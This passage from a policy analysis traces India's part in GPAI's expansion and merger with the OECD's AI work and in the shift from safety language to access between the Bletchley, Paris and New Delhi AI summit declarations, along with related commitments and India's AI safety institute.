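On balance, the deal was good for the six countries outside the OECD. They exchanged a fragile organisation for a funded one and got equal rights in writing. They gave up the chance to build a secretariat outside the OECD, which might have suited a body meant to draw in the Global South. But that would have required money and a willing host, and the members had just failed to agree on far less demanding matters.

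The merger was less clearly good for countries still waiting to join. It added sixteen governments that could block their applications.

### Who joined

In December 2023, GPAI's members were the EU and 28 countries, 22 of which belonged to the OECD. When GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI, the other 16 OECD countries joined automatically, bringing the number of countries to 44. The new members were Austria, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia and Switzerland.

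Only Colombia and Costa Rica were middle-income countries under the World Bank's July 2024 income groups. Both already had access to the OECD's work on AI, and Colombia helped lead its working party. The table uses the same income groups throughout and leaves out the EU.

| Date | Member countries | Outside the OECD | Low- and middle-income | Share low- and middle-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 14% |
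| December 2023 | 28 | 6 | 7 | 25% |
| July 2024 | 44 | 6 | 9 | 20% |
| Mid-2026 | 46 | 8 | 9 | 20% |

Most of the widening happened before India became lead chair. Between 2020 and 2023, the number of low- and middle-income members rose from two, India and Mexico, to seven, as Argentina, Brazil, Senegal, Serbia and Turkey joined. Brookings credited GPAI's growth in those years to Canadian and French diplomacy. The merger then added two more low- and middle-income members but reduced the group's share of the membership, because most of the OECD countries that came with them were rich. No country classed as low-income has joined, and Senegal is still the only African member.

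The result is slightly more favourable if the Global South is defined politically, as the members of the Group of 77, the caucus of developing countries at the UN. They made up five of GPAI's 28 countries (18 per cent) in December 2023 and nine of 46 (20 per cent) in mid-2026. Of the four additions, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica came in through the OECD, and the fourth is Saudi Arabia.

When the merger was announced, the OECD (2024) emphasised that the partnership covered six continents and hoped to welcome developing and emerging economies. GPAI already had members on all six continents. Wyckoff concluded that the new body was diverse enough to escape criticism over inclusivity. His view makes sense from the OECD's side, since the merger brought six countries from outside into its work on AI, but the sixteen countries that GPAI gained were ones the OECD already served.

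The OECD's current list adds only Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income countries, to the 44 countries at the merger. *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), from Malta's Ministry for the Economy, announced the country's admission on 13 February 2026, and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) reported Saudi Arabia's accession eight days later.

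At a meeting of GPAI ministers during the Paris summit in February 2025, Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda said they wanted to join, according to the French Foreign Ministry. Four of them were low- or middle-income countries, and Rwanda would have been GPAI's first low-income member. More than a year later only Malta had joined, although the North Africa Post had run the headline *Morocco to join Global Partnership on AI*.

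It is unclear whether the other six completed their applications or whether a member objected. The annual fee is unlikely to have stopped any of them. The requirement to nominate qualified experts may be harder to meet, and it means a country needs AI expertise to join a body that could help it acquire that expertise. GPAI's members would find it difficult to reject Rwanda or Cambodia under the human-rights condition after admitting Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy.

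India is only partly responsible for this record. A chair can encourage applicants and put membership on the agenda, but it cannot admit members alone, and India's term as lead chair had ended before the seven came forward. Still, India had promised to work towards expansion, and no country outside both GPAI and the OECD joined during its term.

### What became of shared computing and agriculture

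India's main agriculture event was an online meeting on 3 April 2024, with 95 people from 24 countries. They heard about existing projects, such as one in Colombia that used satellite images to advise farmers and cut fertiliser use by 30 per cent, according to MeitY's *Report on GPAI Sustainable Agriculture Convening* (2025). They then discussed crops, markets and climate in three groups for forty minutes. Participants complained that farmers had little reason to share data and that agencies in different countries duplicated one another's work.

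The organisers wanted to answer the second complaint with a repository of AI tools that all partners could add to. This would have given partners modest but useful access, because a tool that predicts pests in one country can often be adapted for another. But ministers did not mention the repository in the Belgrade declaration that December, nor did the co-chairs in their summary of the February 2026 Council. Agriculture remained on both lists of priorities.

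A panel at the July 2024 meeting discussed the plan for shared computing and data, according to the Indian ministry's report, published by GPAI (2024). Sushil Pal, a ministry official, argued that developing countries had come late to setting standards for the internet and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Rudra Chaudhuri of Carnegie India, a research institute, recalled a Nigerian diplomat asking what practical benefits AI would bring. Managers from Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and AMD spoke about partnerships and skills. The ministry listed eleven highlights and outcomes, including the audience size and the merger, but no shared chips or datasets.

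India could have done more to fulfil the promise of the previous December by opening even a small part of the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised computing to researchers from Senegal or Colombia. GPAI's later declarations and summaries contain no such offer.

### The Council returns to New Delhi

After Belgrade, ministers were due to meet in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025). It is not clear whether the GPAI Council met there, and the official list, *GPAI Declarations*, has no entry after December 2024. India's electronics ministry hosted a GPAI Council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit. The co-chairs, Singapore and South Korea, issued a summary instead of a declaration, which all members would have had to approve.

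In that summary, GPAI (2026) praised the merger as a success and pointed to Malta and Saudi Arabia as evidence of growing interest in membership. It called expansion based on shared values an important objective. The summary omitted the focus on low- and middle-income countries that ministers had put in both New Delhi declarations. In Belgrade, ministers had still looked forward to members from "developing and emerging economies", but the co-chairs wrote only of diverse national and regional perspectives.

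Their programme focused mostly on information and guidance. They wanted live data on countries' computing capacity, more research on AI agents, wider participation in a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, and more open-source tools in the OECD's catalogue. The item closest to India's original aim was an AI policy toolkit, which GPAI would develop with countries and regions outside its membership. A government with few specialists could use it without joining GPAI or paying a fee, so it may reach more poor countries than GPAI's own expansion has. The toolkit would help them write a national AI policy, but they would still have to find computing power and data elsewhere.

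## Whether access displaced safety from Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley in November 2023, India and 27 other countries warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In New Delhi in February 2026, India and nearly 90 others endorsed a text that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". India bears some responsibility for the change, because it hosted the New Delhi summit and co-chaired the earlier one in Paris. But most of the safety language had been dropped by the end of the Paris summit, and governments promised little on access to replace it.

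### What India said and endorsed at Bletchley

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, who represented India at Bletchley Park, called AI "the next big opportunity" and said India viewed it in terms of openness, safety, trust and accountability, according to ThePrint's *India, 27 other countries and EU sign first international declaration*. He added that a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, should shape technology and its rules. On the second day he joined ministerial round tables on frontier risks and on sharing the opportunities of AI. IndiaAI, the government division that runs the mission, reports that he spoke there about holding platforms accountable and mitigating "user harm". Governments usually use this language about social media companies, and it fits fraud and deepfakes better than the dangers Britain had called the summit to discuss.

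The text India endorsed went much further. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", because people might misuse them or developers might fail to keep them in line with human intentions. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them, and agreed to support an international research network on frontier AI safety.

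India also got language it wanted. Governments welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, and twice accepted that approaches to risk may differ with "national circumstances". Some of the wording came almost unchanged from September's G20 declaration. The Bletchley text has the same list of concerns, from human rights to data protection, in the same order. It also shares the "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and the phrase "responsibly for good and for all".

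The 2023 Bletchley Declaration covered both access and safety, though it gave safety more weight. Governments set themselves an agenda on frontier risk but only welcomed what others might do on development.

In Seoul in May 2024, India joined the ministers' statement but not the leaders' Seoul Declaration. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) note India's absence from the declaration in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the research institute Carnegie India.

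### Paris

Co-chairing the Paris summit gave India a prominent speaking role. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, invited Modi to open the plenary, and Modi also gave a concluding address, according to the Embassy of India, Paris. He also offered to host the next summit. In a joint statement published by PMINDIA (2025), India and France described the summit as building on those at Bletchley and Seoul. It is unclear how much of the closing text India wrote.

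That text, the AI Action Summit's statement (2025), lists making AI accessible to reduce digital divides as its first priority. Governments stressed the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build capacity. They also announced a platform for public-interest AI, with India among its founding members, to support projects with data, computing power, model development, auditing, talent and finance. The platform is the closest governments came in the three summit texts to creating a body that could deliver access.

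They said much less about danger. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". They did not repeat the warning of catastrophe or mention biotechnology.

The United States and Britain declined to endorse the statement, apparently for opposite reasons. Britain wanted more on national security. The United States objected to wording on international governance, according to an unnamed official quoted by the Financial Times and cited in The Wire. In his Paris speech, the American vice president, J.D. Vance, had tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios described it a year later (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Restoring the Bletchley language might have satisfied Britain, but it would hardly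 have persuaded the United States.

### New Delhi

India chaired a working group on each of its summit's seven themes, with co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has a short passage on each theme and lists at least one initiative for each.

| Theme | Main initiative | What governments did |
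|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Took note of it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI | Took note of it |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools and benchmarks | Recognised its development |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Took note of it |
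| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons | Took note of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a guide to training workers | Took note of them |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure | Recognised the principles, took note of the guide |

The charter is the initiative closest to India's main argument. Its supporters agree to promote access to the basic resources of AI and to back local innovation. It is non-binding, and a government could endorse the declaration without joining the charter. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations as supporters, just over a quarter of those that endorsed the declaration.

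Governments used the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. On danger, they said only that it remained important to understand AI's "potential security aspects", which they did not specify, and that they recognised voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policies.

### The words and the endorsers

The table below counts words in the body of each text, without titles. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", while "safety" does not include "safe".

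| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| "Human rights" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "Developing countries" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Global South" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Countries endorsing | 28 | 58 | 89 |
| African countries among them | 3 | 7 | 12 |

Singh and colleagues found 15 references to safety in the Bletchley text, six in the Paris text and none in the New Delhi text. Their counts match these figures once "safe" is added. Word counts are a crude measure, because governments can describe a danger without calling it a risk. But the New Delhi text also has no equivalent of the Bletchley passages on misuse, loss of control or testing by developers.

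The terms dropped in the lower rows are more surprising. India presented the summit as the Global South's turn to lead, yet the text mentions neither the Global South nor developing countries. It refers instead to enabling "all countries" to develop and use AI. It also omits the word "governance", although India had argued since Paris that access is part of governance.

The list of endorsers grew after the summit. India announced 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The 91 endorsers include the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so 89 are countries. Singh and colleagues reported 92 countries in April, so the African total may be slightly higher than twelve.

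India gathered many more countries than any previous host, but Africa's share of the endorsers rose only slightly, from 11 per cent at Bletchley to 12 per cent in Paris and 13 per cent in New Delhi. From Bletchley to New Delhi, the number of African countries quadrupled, while the total number of countries slightly more than tripled. Nigeria, which had endorsed both earlier texts, is not among the 2026 endorsers, nor are South Africa and the African Union Commission, which had endorsed the Paris statement.

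### Why the safety language went

India's agenda explains part of the change. India chose "impact" as the theme and wanted governments to talk about using AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) links the new emphasis to many countries' fear that costs, regulation or unsuitable systems will shut them out of AI.

But if India had written the text only to suit itself, it would have kept "developing countries". It would probably also have kept some form of "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's speech. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) notes that the theme is absent from the final text. India was not avoiding the word "safety" either. The working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations, according to the same consultancy. Global Government Forum's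 *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed* reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, spoke at the summit of finding "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and of putting human safety at the heart of AI.

France had already begun the shift. The word "risk" appeared 18 times in the Bletchley declaration but only once in the Paris statement. According to Nolan's (2026) report for Fortune, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, some policymakers in New Delhi saw the event as a natural continuation of the French summit. India co-chaired the Paris summit, however, so it bears some responsibility for the shift. France's example also doesn't explain the whole change, because the Paris statement still covered human rights, developing countries and a UN dialogue on governance, all of which the New Delhi declaration omitted the following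 year.

India most likely made those later cuts because it wanted the United States to endorse the text. The American government had refused to endorse the Paris statement and opposed global governance of AI, but in New Delhi it could endorse a text that promised to respect national sovereignty and left out the UN. Brookings likewise suggests that the voluntary wording made American support possible. India probably did not need to make the cuts for China, which had endorsed both earlier texts with their references to safety and human rights. DGA Group says that governments seem to have softened some provisions under outside pressure, but does not say whose.

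The timing fits a bargain between officials. On 10 February, nine days before leaders met, the Council of the European Union circulated a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), to its members. The draft is almost identical to the final text and already lacks the words "risk", "safety" and "human rights". India's government said it then delayed publication by a day to collect more endorsements, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Drafts from before 10 February would show who asked for which cut.

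However, the United States had other reasons to be friendly. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and the materials used to make them. If that agreement pleased the American government, it might have accepted a slightly stronger declaration. Britain's endorsement is harder to explain, because the New Delhi text says less about severe dangers than the Paris text Britain had rejected.

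### Wider participation as a gain

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome included none of this. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw the American endorsement as a sign that companies approved of the agenda. She called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to the Khaleej Times report.

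Supporters of the summit reply that more countries now take part and that this matters in itself. Singh and colleagues argue that India established the spread of AI and its effects on development as legitimate aims of international cooperation, on a par with safety. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, said it was good for the world that India rejected the idea of AI as a race between the United States and China, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. The summit was also designed to be easy to join, since governments could pick the initiatives that suited them, as CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy research centre, explains.

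This is a gain for countries that Britain never invited to Bletchley. A finance or health ministry that sends officials to a summit may come home with contacts, ideas and perhaps a partner for a project. But the 89 endorsements are less significant as an agreement than they look, because it is easy to endorse a text that imposes no obligations. The 28 countries at Bletchley, including the United States and China, agreed on the contentious claim that the most advanced models might cause a catastrophe.

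India also did not have to choose between access and safety. In Paris, more than twice as many countries as at Bletchley endorsed a text that still mentioned safety, human rights and help for developing countries. The wider support in New Delhi came partly from the United States, Britain and Russia, which already had a strong voice in world affairs.

Some advocates of a fairer distribution of AI are also dissatisfied. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Ramya Chandrasekhar and Renata Ávila (2026) see a continuing bargain in which countries of the Global South offer their resources, land and access to their populations to help companies expand AI. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that solidarity and the effects of AI on society were never central to the summits. On this view, poorer countries gained little from what governments gave up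 on safety, so safety was not sacrificed for their benefit.

### What companies promised, and the two commons

In New Delhi, thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, voluntarily promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve the testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultures. In Seoul, by contrast, sixteen companies had made commitments about the severe risks of frontier models.

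The first promise required little of the largest developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies in 2025 of how people use their chatbots. The second is more useful and partly about safety. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice in English can fail in a language for which developers have little data, so better testing in Hindi or Swahili would protect people whom earlier tests had missed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

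The Trusted AI Commons would combine access and safety most directly. It is meant to give governments free tools for evaluating and auditing models, reducing bias and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). A regulator in Tanzania, for instance, could check whether an AI system is fair before the state buys it. India is to host a small secretariat, and a steering group is to meet twice a year. According to CPPR, 22 countries had endorsed the project as of February, including Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Nigeria, but not the United States. DGA Group reported that the commons had not yet opened to the public that month, and it is unclear whether it has since.

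The Global AI Impact Commons started more quickly. It describes AI tools already in use, with their results, costs and staffing needs, so that other countries can judge whether to copy them. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system for Indian courts that its developers are now trying out in African countries with a similar common-law tradition. Carnegie India helped to create the collection, yet Singh and colleagues warn that it could become an unreliable archive without permanent staff and funding. They also want it to include failures. That would be valuable, since a health ministry choosing a diagnostic tool needs to know where similar tools have gone wrong.

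India is behind schedule on its own promise of more computing power. At the summit, it set a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. The IndiaAI Mission's known total is less than half of that, even including the further round it was planning in October.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

After Bletchley, several governments set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study how to measure their risks. India announced its own in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, dates the launch to March 2024, but that is when the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. India's institute is a "hub and spokes" network of separate cells with particular tasks, rather than one laboratory. This arrangement is cheap and draws on existing expertise, but it may be less suited to testing a frontier model, which takes a permanent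 team, a lot of computing power and the developer's cooperation.

The mission had meanwhile funded thirteen safety projects. In one, the Indian Institute of Technology, Jodhpur, is working on "machine unlearning", a way to make a model forget false or harmful training data without retraining it. But before the New Delhi summit, the Atlantic Council noted that India's AI safety institute was missing from the agenda. India was also not a founding member of the international network of safety institutes, which first met in November 2024 and included Kenya. It is unclear whether India has joined since. Membership would let Indian researchers help design the tests that other governments use, the kind of influence India says the Global South lacks.

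By the autumn of 2026, people in India were publicly debating this weakness. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waited, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world". Six days later Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, called for wider consultation on safety rules and said India must be part of it. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Jodhpur institute, pointed to a shortage of Indian benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. India had this shortage while it was offering to host a library of safety tests for poorer countries.

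The government has begun to talk more about safety but has not slowed its AI push. In September, technology ministry sources said they were concerned about safety but saw no reason for India to hold back, because it concentrates on applications, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). That reasoning is only partly reassuring, because Indian companies build many of their applications on frontier models from abroad, and a dangerous flaw in one of them could reach Indian users too.

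On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days, focusing on safety, security and skills, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). The paper had still not appeared in early December. The ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).
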